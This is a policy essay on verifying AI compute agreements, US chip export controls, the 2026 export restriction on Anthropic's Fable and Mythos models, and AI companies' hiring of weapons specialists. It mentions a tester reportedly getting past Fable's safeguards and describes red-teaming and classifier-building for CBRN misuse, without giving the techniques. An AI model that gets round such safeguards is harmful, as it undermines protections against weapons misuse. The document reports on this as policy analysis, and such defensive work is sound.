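Scher and Thiergart add a cruder method, limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal connections and a slow link to the outside. It could still answer users' questions in text, but it could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates needed to train a model together with other groups. Inspectors would not need to read any code. The method resembles the gate at Votkinsk, where inspectors controlled an exit and left the inside of the factory alone.

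Most of this hardware is not ready for use against a hostile government. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all three hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on computing in data centres today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where inspectors would have to examine equipment that armies keep secret.

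### Hidden sites, secrets and violations

Even perfect checks on declared sites would miss a secret one. Before the 1990s, IAEA safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Baker writes that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while under inspection, and that the shock led governments to strengthen the system considerably. The IAEA now also uses open sources and tips from national intelligence agencies, and it has wider rights to investigate suspect sites in states that have accepted an additional agreement.

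The other three layers that Baker and colleagues propose, partly for this problem, rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. All have precedents and need no new chips, but nobody knows how well they would work. The few people who know about a violation may be too loyal to report it, or may lie convincingly in interviews. Experience of inspections probably helps here, because someone who has questioned plant managers and compared their answers with shipping records has practised a skill that a chip designer has had no reason to learn. Krawec sees this kind of comparison as the main strength of IAEA safeguards, which check a state's declarations against the agency's own measurements and outside information.

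Inspection also exposes secrets, but Baker finds some reassurance in what states have accepted before. Nearly all of them agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Data-centre locations seem no more sensitive than that. The models inside are more sensitive, because a thief could copy in minutes a model that cost billions to develop, whereas someone who learned the layout of an enrichment plant would still have to build one.

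Proposals for AI therefore try to let inspectors get an answer without seeing the underlying data. Scher and Thiergart describe secure areas within chips that would run only code approved by both sides. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that both sides have checked. Both designs protect secrets only if both governments trust the equipment, so they would have to verify it first. Arms control inspectors have also had to consider whether someone had tampered with their instruments, but a hidden flaw in a modern chip is far harder to find than one in a camera or a seal.

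The nuclear precedent is least encouraging on the last step, responding to a violation. The IAEA cannot punish a state, but its board can report one to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Baker and colleagues borrow a rule from nonproliferation that lets inspectors treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. This helps when inspectors lack proof, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act. The problem would be worse with AI because the United States and China, the states most likely to be suspected, both hold vetoes.

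### Who would do the inspecting?

One of the sprint teams at Uppsala, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, used data on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties among many states, inspectors came from an international institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% in two-party treaties. These institutions also relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

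Andersson Sundén and colleagues use these patterns to design a new organisation for a future AI treaty with many members. Its main layer would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and patterns in cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and others when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would also automatically trigger a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected violator. Under existing treaties, a state must make the accusation, and the researchers observe that states don't do so when the suspect has a powerful protector. An automatic trigger would remove the need for an accuser, although it could not force a government to admit the inspectors.

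The data support the proposal less firmly than the percentages suggest. They record what negotiators chose, which may differ from what worked, and most of the treaties concern objects much easier to recognise than a forbidden computation. Another team at the same sprint, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, also found in *Who Watches?* that the number of parties best predicted the type of inspector. But they recommend starting with direct government oversight of AI laboratories while preparing the international institutions, so the record alone evidently does not determine which should come first.

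Andersson Sundén and colleagues identify staffing as one of the difficulties. They put the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW, its chemical weapons counterpart, at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers on the most advanced AI at $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years, and already loses experienced people as a result. Former nuclear inspectors could accept the salary, but they would lack the engineers' knowledge of chips and models.

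### Who wrote the AI verification papers?

So far, few of the people designing these checks have been inspectors. Five of the main works since 2023 are Baker's study, Scher and Thiergart's report, the six-layer paper by Baker and colleagues, the report by Harack and colleagues, and Krawec's comparison. They have 33 different authors, three of whom appear on two works. The table sorts the authors by documented work in nuclear verification or, if they have none, by affiliation on the paper.

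| Background or affiliation | Authors |
|---|---|
| Documented post in IAEA safeguards (Krawec, Alvira) | 2 |
| Nuclear or arms control institute (Yanliang Pan, Vincent Boulanin) | 2 |
| Organisation devoted to AI | 15 |
| University, general think tank or other body | 13 |
| No affiliation stated | 1 |

At least two of the 33 authors, or 6%, had therefore worked in nuclear verification. Including Pan, of the James Martin Center, and Boulanin, who runs the AI programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, brings the share to 12%. Affiliations may not reflect earlier careers, so the true figure may be higher, but even six authors would be fewer than one in five. Affiliations also don't show how many of the other 29 trained in computer science and how many in policy. Almost half of the 33 were at organisations devoted to AI, ten of them at a single Oxford institute.

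The nuclear specialists also had a limited part in the most technical work. The paper by Harack and colleagues lists its 27 authors roughly in order of contribution, with Pan eighth and Alvira twenty-fourth. The two reports that work out the hardware checks in most detail, one by Scher and Thiergart and the other by Baker and colleagues, have no authors from specialist nuclear institutes.

Nuclear knowledge reached this literature mainly through documents. Baker's 2023 study, written at Stanford, drew its account of how verification works mostly from a textbook and treaty texts. For the politics, Baker used reports of the negotiations and the recollections of Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START. These sources were apparently enough to explain how the system works and where it had failed, but Baker warns that they leave out many details of the negotiations and that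 the study therefore probably misses important aspects of the politics. People who took part could supply some of these details, such as which intrusions the other side refused and what it wanted in return for accepting them. The six-layer paper also relied on 18 expert interviews, and consulting a former negotiator this way costs far less than recruiting one.

Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and rated how easily each could have an AI equivalent. Of the three she discusses at length, the most feasible is the agency's database of open sources. It collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour daily correcting its labels. She proposes a public version for AI that would cover model releases, patents and hardware shipments, and would need no government's permission. Krawec once did this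 kind of work herself. An outsider would be unlikely to know about the daily label correction, but her experience may also make her see the work's value more readily than its limits. The IAEA uses open sources to supplement inspections, and a database of published material could not replace them.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Some of the firmest doubts about a nuclear model for AI come from nuclear weapons specialists. In June 2023, a month after OpenAI's leaders suggested "something like an IAEA", Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis argued at Chatham House, a London think tank, that the nuclear governance model would not work for AI. Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center questioned the IAEA model in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the same month. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn later called nonproliferation the wrong framework in the online magazine *AI Frontiers*.

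Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the case in more detail for a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026. His essay, published in the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), includes the reminder that "fissile material is not compute" (computing power). Only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a nuclear weapon, and physics largely determines how much of either is dangerous. There is no comparable threshold of computing power above which an AI system becomes dangerous, because data, training methods and model design also matter. States have also always controlled the nuclear material in weapons programmes, whereas private companies make and distribute most of the world's computing power.

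Panda also sees a political obstacle: a bargain like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty will be hard to reach among countries that lead in AI, those close behind and those with little of it. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections and gained access to civilian nuclear technology, while the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. The 60 or so people at the roundtable also doubted that anyone could create a full equivalent of the nonproliferation regime for AI. Several preferred to begin with voluntary commitments, regular meetings of experts and small areas of agreement.

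The organisers of Asilomar share part of this view. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, write that AI is a poor fit for treaties that limit things states can define and monitor. They want AI companies, governments and weapons experts to agree on restraint before capabilities spread, and they plan a second conference for April 2027. In this approach, nuclear expertise is still useful for judging which capabilities are dangerous, but inspection methods have a smaller role.

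Krawec replies that critics usually reject the IAEA as an institution without examining its tools, and she takes no position on whether AI needs its own IAEA. Many of the tools have nothing to do with radioactivity. A government, a company or a group of researchers could adopt a method for comparing declarations with other evidence without creating a new UN agency. Baker counts the need to restrict both corporate and government activity as something the AI and nuclear cases have in common. That somewhat weakens Panda's contrast, since he compares AI companies with weapons programmes, while the IAEA spends much of its time inspecting civilian plants.

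The reply is less convincing on thresholds. If better training methods halve the computing needed for a dangerous model, an inventory will still be accurate, but a limit set the year before will be twice as high as it should be. An AI inspectorate would have to revise its limits every year or two, whereas the IAEA could start from fairly stable physics. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether a developer obeyed a technical rule doesn't show whether the rule makes anyone safer, and they leave that question to others.

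Krawec's own ratings partly support the critics. She gives a high rating to the public database, which needs nobody's consent, a medium one to voluntary reports from companies, and a low one to the compulsory inventory, the tool closest to real safeguards. The methods may transfer without the institution, but the most useful ones require access that only a law or an agreement between governments can guarantee. Scher and Thiergart reach much the same conclusion from the technical side. They note that physical access to data centres can often replace technology that doesn't yet exist, if governments are willing to grant it.

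Experiments are needed to show whether the hardware works, and engineers have begun to run them. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes a pilot in which Amodo, an engineering firm, is fitting network taps to a rack of AI chips and repeating samples of their work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing similar methods against a government-funded team of attackers, who control the test plan and publish both failures and successes. Amodo is encouraged by Project Vela, the American research programme that developed ways to detect nuclear tests. It now hopes to be joined mainly by other technical teams, who would build their own verification systems and test them against specific claims.

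## What did export control specialists bring to AI policy?

Export control specialists gave AI policy a licensing system that was already in use for other goods. American officials have used it since 2022 to decide who may buy the most advanced AI chips, while no treaty yet lets inspectors into AI data centres. But the analysts who first proposed using licensing against China's AI industry had mostly worked on AI or China before they worked on licences.

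### Following one chip

Nvidia's H200, an AI chip one generation behind the company's best, is made in Taiwan, but American law applies to it under the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers goods made anywhere if American technology contributed to their production. The first Trump administration applied this obscure rule to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, after suppliers had avoided an earlier ban by arguing that goods not shipped from the United States were not American exports.

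A specialist would first find the chip's entry, 3A090, on the Commerce Department's control list. An entry has to describe a product by its measurable properties, or a seller could avoid the controls by renaming the product. For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score.

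Someone must then decide which score is too high. The October 2022 controls stopped sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, and Commerce banned those a year later. The threshold in that second rule came from negotiation as well as engineering, and officials argued for months about where to put it. Commerce proposed allowing a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, a person familiar with the debate told The Wire China, but three other agencies and the White House refused.

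The H200 is well above that threshold, and until January 2026 licensing officers had to presume they would refuse any sale to China. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains the rule that replaced this presumption with case-by-case review. The applicant must report the chip's technical specifications and have an independent American laboratory confirm them. It must also show that exports to China and Macau stay below half of what it has shipped to American customers, measured in TPP. If Americans had bought two million H200s, Chinese buyers could get just under one million. According to Tang and Tran's memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), some researchers expect roughly that number to be allowed. Routing the chips through an American laboratory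 also lets the government collect a 25% tariff.

The officer has to consider the buyer too. The seller submits the buyer's procedures for screening its own customers, describes the site's physical security, and names any remote users in China, Russia and six other places. Reviewers look for links to the military, intelligence services or surveillance. Most of this is hard to check once the chips arrive. Tang and Tran point out that a buyer can move the chips after import or hide the real user behind a shell company. In 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had two enforcement officers in mainland China and one in Hong Kong.

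Since 19 November 2026, the seller has also needed a licence to ship the H200s to Malaysia. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips sold there may end up with a forbidden user. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the seller files reports.

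The same rule applies when a Chinese company rents chips over the internet instead of importing them. The seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, in any country, will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. The January tariff order gives chips of about the H200's class a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, so the threshold equals roughly 690 to 860 of them.

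BIS counts data centres that work as a single unit as one, because a customer could otherwise rent 600 chips at each of several sites. Customers could still spread the work over many accounts that appear unconnected. Members of a working group that advised Tang and Tran thought that if a job could run on ten separate clusters, regulators might have to set the threshold ten times lower, which would subject far more ordinary users to monitoring. Software that reports which country a chip is in would help, but in early 2026 it seemed to work only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

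### Who designed the chip controls?

The career officials had worked on export controls for decades. Matthew Borman joined BIS's legal office in 1992 and helped lead the bureau's export administration from 2001. Eileen Albanese ran the office that processes licence applications for sensitive technology from 2008, according to Akin (2025), the law firm that later hired both her and Borman. Her office handled night-vision equipment, encryption and satellites as well as semiconductors. Kevin Kurland spent 28 years at BIS and led export enforcement from 2020. None of them had to change jobs to work on AI, because the October 2022 controls added it to their existing work.

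Trade lawyers move between government and private practice more often. Steven Emme worked at BIS on an earlier reform of defence export rules, advised companies at Akin, and returned to BIS as chief of staff and chief strategy officer. A lawyer who has advised exporters on how to comply probably knows where they will look for gaps in a new rule. Akin (2025) calls Emme "a key architect" of many of the bureau's most important recent actions, but the description comes from its announcement of him as a new partner.

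The AI and China analysts moved the other way, from AI policy into export controls. Chris McGuire had led research at the congressional commission on AI. Jason Matheny had led CSET, the Georgetown think tank where Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports urging tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment. All five worked in the Biden administration, mostly at the White House, and they began planning the equipment controls during the presidential transition. Several former officials described Chhabra to The Wire China as a key architect who aligned the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State.

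These analysts seem to have supplied most of the plan. President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, before Alan Estevez, who headed BIS when they came out, took office that April (BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Welcomes Under Secretary Alan Estevez* (2022)). Estevez belonged to none of the three groups and had spent most of his career buying equipment for the Pentagon. But the analysts depended on methods that others had developed. McGuire himself says that the first Trump administration "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools", and the rules still required people who could classify products and judge applications. The reporting may also favour the White House staff, since it relies heavily on unnamed former officials, and no source gives the number of people who worked on the drafting.

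Estevez later described a checklist he and his colleagues used before any major control. They asked what the control was meant to achieve, whether it was likely to work, whether they could enforce it and what it would cost industry. They also asked whether they needed allies and how the other side might retaliate. Two decisions in 2026 tested whether the government still had people who could answer such questions.

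### Controls on two AI models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, essentially its more powerful Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June it received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

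The letter was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), and whoever drafted this one knew it was the fastest tool. Commerce has used them fairly regularly for chips, usually to stop sales to particular buyers.

The details fit less well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a provision on military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, but the letter applied to every foreign national. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.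 That concern explains why the letter cited the provision, but not why a Canadian office worker lost access.

It was also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law can treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But someone who asks Fable a question never sees its weights, the numbers that make up the model. BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and had said potential access to technology does not amount to releasing it.

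Commerce could answer that a rival can train its own model on enough of Fable's replies, a technique called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay disputes this because sharing the version of a program that computers run does not count as a deemed export, even though engineers can reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein, who is somewhat more sympathetic to the government, thinks some answers, such as help in building a cyberweapon, might be controlled technology. But he doubts that this could justify banning all foreign access unless Anthropic's filters had failed.

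David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI, and Anthropic disagreed about whether Fable's safeguards had failed. Sacks said that a trusted partner had got past them in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Jeffrey Kessler, who now heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the government had made its own assessment. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the assessment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in another part of the Commerce Department.

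The government therefore had people who could test models and people who knew export law. Hoefer (2026) argues in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that it lacked a published standard for which test results lead to which restrictions. Hoefer adds that officials had not settled whether a dangerous ability is enough to justify restrictions, or whether the model must give an adversary something that other models do not. For chips, total processing performance (TPP) thresholds link a measurement to a licence requirement. Someone experienced in writing control lists would be well suited to draft an equivalent for models, but would need model testers to say what to measure.

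The letter also received little review. The departments of State, Defense and Energy examine ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said that an "is informed" letter did not need their formal approval. Asking Estevez's question about enforcement would have exposed the nationality problem before the letter went out. It might also have drawn attention to Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom could have helped fix the weakness that worried officials.

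R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes further, arguing that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. That seems too strong for a model that runs on its developer's servers, since Anthropic cut off access worldwide within hours. No chip company could do that with chips it had already sold. The argument is much stronger for models whose weights anyone can download.

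Commerce moved closer to ordinary licensing as it eased the controls. On 26 June it exempted Mythos 5 for named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them, DW reported.

### The guidance on Chinese subsidiaries

The other test involved chips. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that sellers need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company with a Chinese ultimate parent, even one outside China. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, took this as an admission that American companies had been selling to such overseas subsidiaries for more than a year, in its brief *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026). Trump administration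 officials disputed that there had been any gap in the controls, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

The October 2023 rule extended the controls to overseas facilities of Chinese companies. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that also included a licence requirement for these facilities. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but didn't say what would happen to that requirement. Officials can argue that the obligation never lapsed, but sellers could reasonably have been unsure. Morrison Foerster also says it was unclear after May 2025 which parts of the rule still applied.

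Nobody has published the number of chips sold this way. FDD points to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries operate, but the region was also building data centres for other customers. FDD notes that companies could keep using chips they had bought without a licence. This suggests that officials knew of such purchases or thought them likely, but it is little help in estimating their scale. Tech Times refers to an 18-month gap, although just over 12 months passed between the May 2025 announcement and the guidance.

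Before officials abandon a rule, someone has to work out which older requirements it absorbed and make sure those remain clear. That expertise was missing here. Commerce announced its decision to abandon the Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, but BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026, 18 months later. Borman and Albanese, who had more than 60 years at the bureau between them, had left shortly before the announcement. Akin announced their hiring on 6 May 2025.

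That timing is suggestive, but Kurland was still at BIS for part of 2025 and served as acting head of the staff who write and apply the controls. Expert advice may also have had less influence by then. The Wire China found that BIS staff did not help draft some major policies in 2025, and BIS (2026) announced that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The loss of staff at BIS still matters, but keeping more of them would not have helped if nobody consulted them.

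### Can chip controls hold back AI development?

Some critics think even well-drafted controls cannot achieve their aim. Chinese companies have produced models close to the best American ones despite more than three years of restrictions. They can rent chips abroad, buy smuggled ones, train their models on the answers of American ones or make better use of weaker hardware. Even Gina Raimondo, Commerce Secretary when the controls began, called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" in December 2024. Critics also object that the restrictions encourage China to build its own chip industry and deprive American companies of money for research.

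Estevez accepts part of this. He told The Wire China in 2026 that export controls "are a time-based tool" and lose their purpose once China can make chips as good as the ones it cannot buy. He says the aim was to slow China down and keep the American lead as large as possible while American companies continued to advance. He thinks smuggling is too small to matter much, but considers rented access a more serious gap, which the November rule was meant to address. He also thinks China was determined to become self-sufficient whatever Washington did, and would have learned from American technology before undercutting the companies that sold it.

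His reply answers the claim that continued improvement in Chinese AI shows the controls failed. It is harder to test whether the controls slowed that improvement by much, since nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done with unlimited chips. Estevez points out that Chinese developers name computing power as their biggest shortage, which is good evidence that the controls hinder them, but not that they hinder them enough to preserve a military advantage. Tang and Tran add that the government has never settled whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow its growth or merely influence how it develops. Licensing officers cannot settle that, and without an answer they have no clear standard for approving or refusing an H200 sale.

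### Where the officials went

The senior officials whose moves are best documented went to companies that advise exporters. Covington announced Estevez's appointment in May 2025 and noted that he is not a lawyer (Covington, 2025). He also sits on the board of Almonty, a critical minerals company, according to a biography published by ARC Shipping (*Alan Estevez*). Beacon Global Strategies hired Kurland for a new practice in export controls and industrial strategy (Beacon Global Strategies, 2026).

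| Official | Last main post at BIS | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Estevez | Under secretary, head of BIS | Covington & Burling, a law firm, since May 2025 |
| Kevin Kurland | Acting head of strategic trade and technology security | Beacon Global Strategies, a consultancy, since January 2026 |
| Matthew Borman | Senior career official for export policy and licensing | Akin, a law firm, since May 2025 |
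| Eileen Albanese | Director of national security controls | Akin, since May 2025 |
| Steven Emme | Chief of staff and chief strategy officer | Akin, since September 2025 |

None of the five biographies mentions a job at an AI developer or an AI safety organisation. Five people are too few to represent the profession, and law firms publicise senior recruits, while job changes among licensing officers rarely get a press release. Still, these careers look more like the usual move from a regulator to the companies it regulates than a move into AI governance. Akin's announcement about Emme named six other former BIS officials at the firm, including a former enforcement agent.

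Some of their knowledge still reaches AI policy. A chip seller that wants to comply with the November rule has to investigate who owns its customers and who will use the chips, and former officials can explain what BIS is likely to accept. The same advice can help a client arrange its business to stay just below a threshold. Borman and Kurland also contribute to public debate as unpaid or part-time non-resident experts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Kurland (2026) wrote about the November rule there, in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, the day before it took effect.

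## Why do AI companies and institutes hire biosecurity and weapons specialists?

AI companies began recruiting biologists, chemists and weapons specialists to write rules for a model's knowledge of weapons. The companies had no comparable rules to build on, whereas export control officials could add AI chips to rules they already administered. A company that promises not to release a model able to help build a weapon needs specialists to define dangerous help, write questions that would reveal it, judge the answers, and decide which requests are ordinary science.

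These judgements began to affect products in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it switched on stronger protections against help with CBRN weapons as a precaution, because the model had done better on the company's tests. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as highly capable in biology under its Preparedness Framework, and also added safeguards. Such safeguards sometimes block legitimate users, so an expert's reading of a test result can now determine what customers get.

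### Deciding what counts as dangerous help

A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker might both ask a chatbot why the cells in a virus culture keep dying, and they might need the same answer. To decide what the chatbot should say, a specialist has to know whether the technique is routine, how easily the person could find the answer elsewhere, and how much it would help someone without training.

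Companies divide this work among several jobs. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* post involves sorting chemical and biological topics into risk categories, which engineers then use in training data, tests and monitoring. Its *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager* turns risk judgements into rules for products and helps decide which institutions may use the more capable biology tools, how OpenAI vets them and when it checks them again. OpenAI wants this manager to consider who the user is, which institution oversees the work and how the requests develop over time, as well as the wording of each request. Licensing officers and people who screen DNA orders do similar work.

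Other specialists do red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone malicious does. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* writes test questions and decides what would count as a dangerous answer. OpenAI also rewards outside researchers who find gaps in its biological safeguards, and the specialist judges how serious each finding is before the company pays.

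Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) combines much of this work in one job, along with reviewing user traffic and responding quickly to dangerous queries. The company has also advertised for someone to investigate suspected biological misuse (*Technical Threat Investigator, Safeguards (CBRN)*) and for a *National Security Policy Lead, Biotech*, who would turn its research on biological models into proposals for government.

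In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had, in five cases, blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Such use is hard to identify when the users are researchers. The company could not simply look for people with no legitimate reason to be in a laboratory, so it had to judge the research itself. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that it did so voluntarily and that no law defined the limit.

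Experts also disagree about what a chatbot can safely say. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave reporters chatbot conversations he considered dangerous for a New York Times investigation, which The Star reprinted as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Google replied that its biologists had reviewed the conversations with its model and found only harmless public information. Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford distinguished plausible-sounding text from what someone would need to act. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who had no part in the exchange, thought some of the logistical details could help skilled biologists. A company that hires a specialist gets an informed opinion, but another specialist might disagree with it.

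### Vacancies and appointments

Press coverage in March 2026 made these jobs widely known. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) cites a BBC report on the Anthropic post and a similar one at OpenAI. The Semafor article describes a vacancy, although its headline reports a hire. Konrad (2026), in *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?*, had already found advertisements from both companies in January, and notes that Google DeepMind had sought a biosecurity researcher more than a year before.

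The companies mostly want people well into a career.

| Post | Experience the company asks for |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical weapons and explosives policy | Doctorate in a relevant field; 5 to 8 or more years in chemical weapons or explosives defence |
| OpenAI, biosecurity product policy | 7 or more years, or equivalent depth, in biosecurity, life sciences, product policy or a related field |
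| OpenAI, biosafety red teaming | At least 8 years of technical CBRN work |
| OpenAI, model policy | Strong expertise in chemistry, biology or a related field; no minimum number of years |

Anthropic treats its figures as signs of a good fit and formally requires only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. It names the IAEA, the OPCW, national laboratories and defence contractors as useful backgrounds, so it is deliberately looking in the older fields. Advertised base pay runs from $158,400, the bottom of the range for the red teaming post, to about $460,000 for OpenAI's *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk*.

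By July 2026 Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent misuse of its models, according to Axios' *Help wanted*. They included an enforcement analyst for radiological and nuclear harms and others for chemicals and explosives. Some dealt with financial scams and cybercrime, so fewer than 32 were for weapons specialists. In August Anthropic advertised for a manager to design policy on conventional weapons (*Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons*, 2026). In September it sought someone to lead the engineers who build its biological tests and classifiers (*Research Manager, Biological Safety*).

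It is much harder to find out who got the jobs. OpenAI has closed the research lead vacancy and another for a specialist in the same risks (OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*). It doesn't seem to have announced a hire for either, and companies sometimes close a vacancy without hiring anyone. Anthropic's chemical weapons post appeared on a job board again on 28 April, three months after Konrad wrote about it. The company could have been struggling to fill it or wanted a second person.

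In February 2026 OpenAI made Dylan Scandinaro its head of preparedness, in charge of anticipating severe risks from its models. He came from another AI company, Anthropic, according to VOI's *OpenAI Hires Former Anthropic Employee as Head of Preparedness*.

Most of the weapons and biosecurity experts publicly known to have worked for AI companies have not changed employer. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, tested a chatbot for its maker before release. Esvelt has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. Both kept their university posts. Konrad says the large AI companies already employ former government agents and counter-terrorism experts, and people with that background may prefer not to publicise a new job.

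### Careers at the testing institutes

Institutes outside the companies publish more about their staff. SecureBio, a Boston non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, is the most useful example. Its AI group began because leading AI companies wanted help working out what their models could do in biology, according to Ben Mueller, a colleague of its first director. Mueller wrote that by 2026 all of those companies and the main government AI agencies worked with it. Companies can therefore use a team of biologists without employing them, and can share the same tests.

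Seth Donoughe had not made his career in biosecurity when SecureBio found him in early 2024. He was a postdoctoral researcher in Chicago, and *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, his 2026 essay on leaving the director's post, describes 16 years as a research biologist studying evolution and cells. He now works on emergency readiness at RAND but remains an adviser. His successor, Jasper Götting, is closer to the specialists this history covers. He earned a doctorate in virology at Hannover Medical School and then worked on disinfecting air with ultraviolet light, according to his profile at MATS, a research training programme. He joined SecureBio in spring 2024 to help lead its virology test.

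Two other scientists help run the group. Andrew Liu had worked on screening DNA orders and on tracing engineered DNA to its source. Jon Sanders had built sampling equipment for the deep ocean and studied the microbes that live in animals. Of these four scientists, two came from biosecurity and two from other parts of biology. AI work has also brought some biologists into biosecurity who might never have entered it otherwise.

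Richard Moulange, the AI and biosecurity policy manager at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, instead brought knowledge of AI to biosecurity. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that he has a doctorate in machine learning applied to biological statistics.

Several people at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security have added AI to an existing specialism. Moritz Hanke studies AI and biological weapons there and holds a part-time fellowship on ending bioweapons at another institute (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Moritz S. Hanke, MD*). Jassi Pannu, a physician, leads research on safety tests for AI models trained on biological data (Biohub's *Jassi Pannu*). Allison Berke, a bioengineer, is a contributing scholar at the centre and a senior engineer at RAND (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Allison Berke*). None of their profiles mentions leaving biosecurity.

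### Nuclear specialists who stayed in government

Companies face an extra difficulty with nuclear weapons, because much of the knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous answer is secret. Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA specialists tested Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret setting from April 2024. Anthropic believed no leading AI model had been in such an environment before.

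After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a level of classification that allowed them to share it. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations automatically. The two sides could not exchange classified files or users' conversations, so Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and the engineers made changes and tried again.

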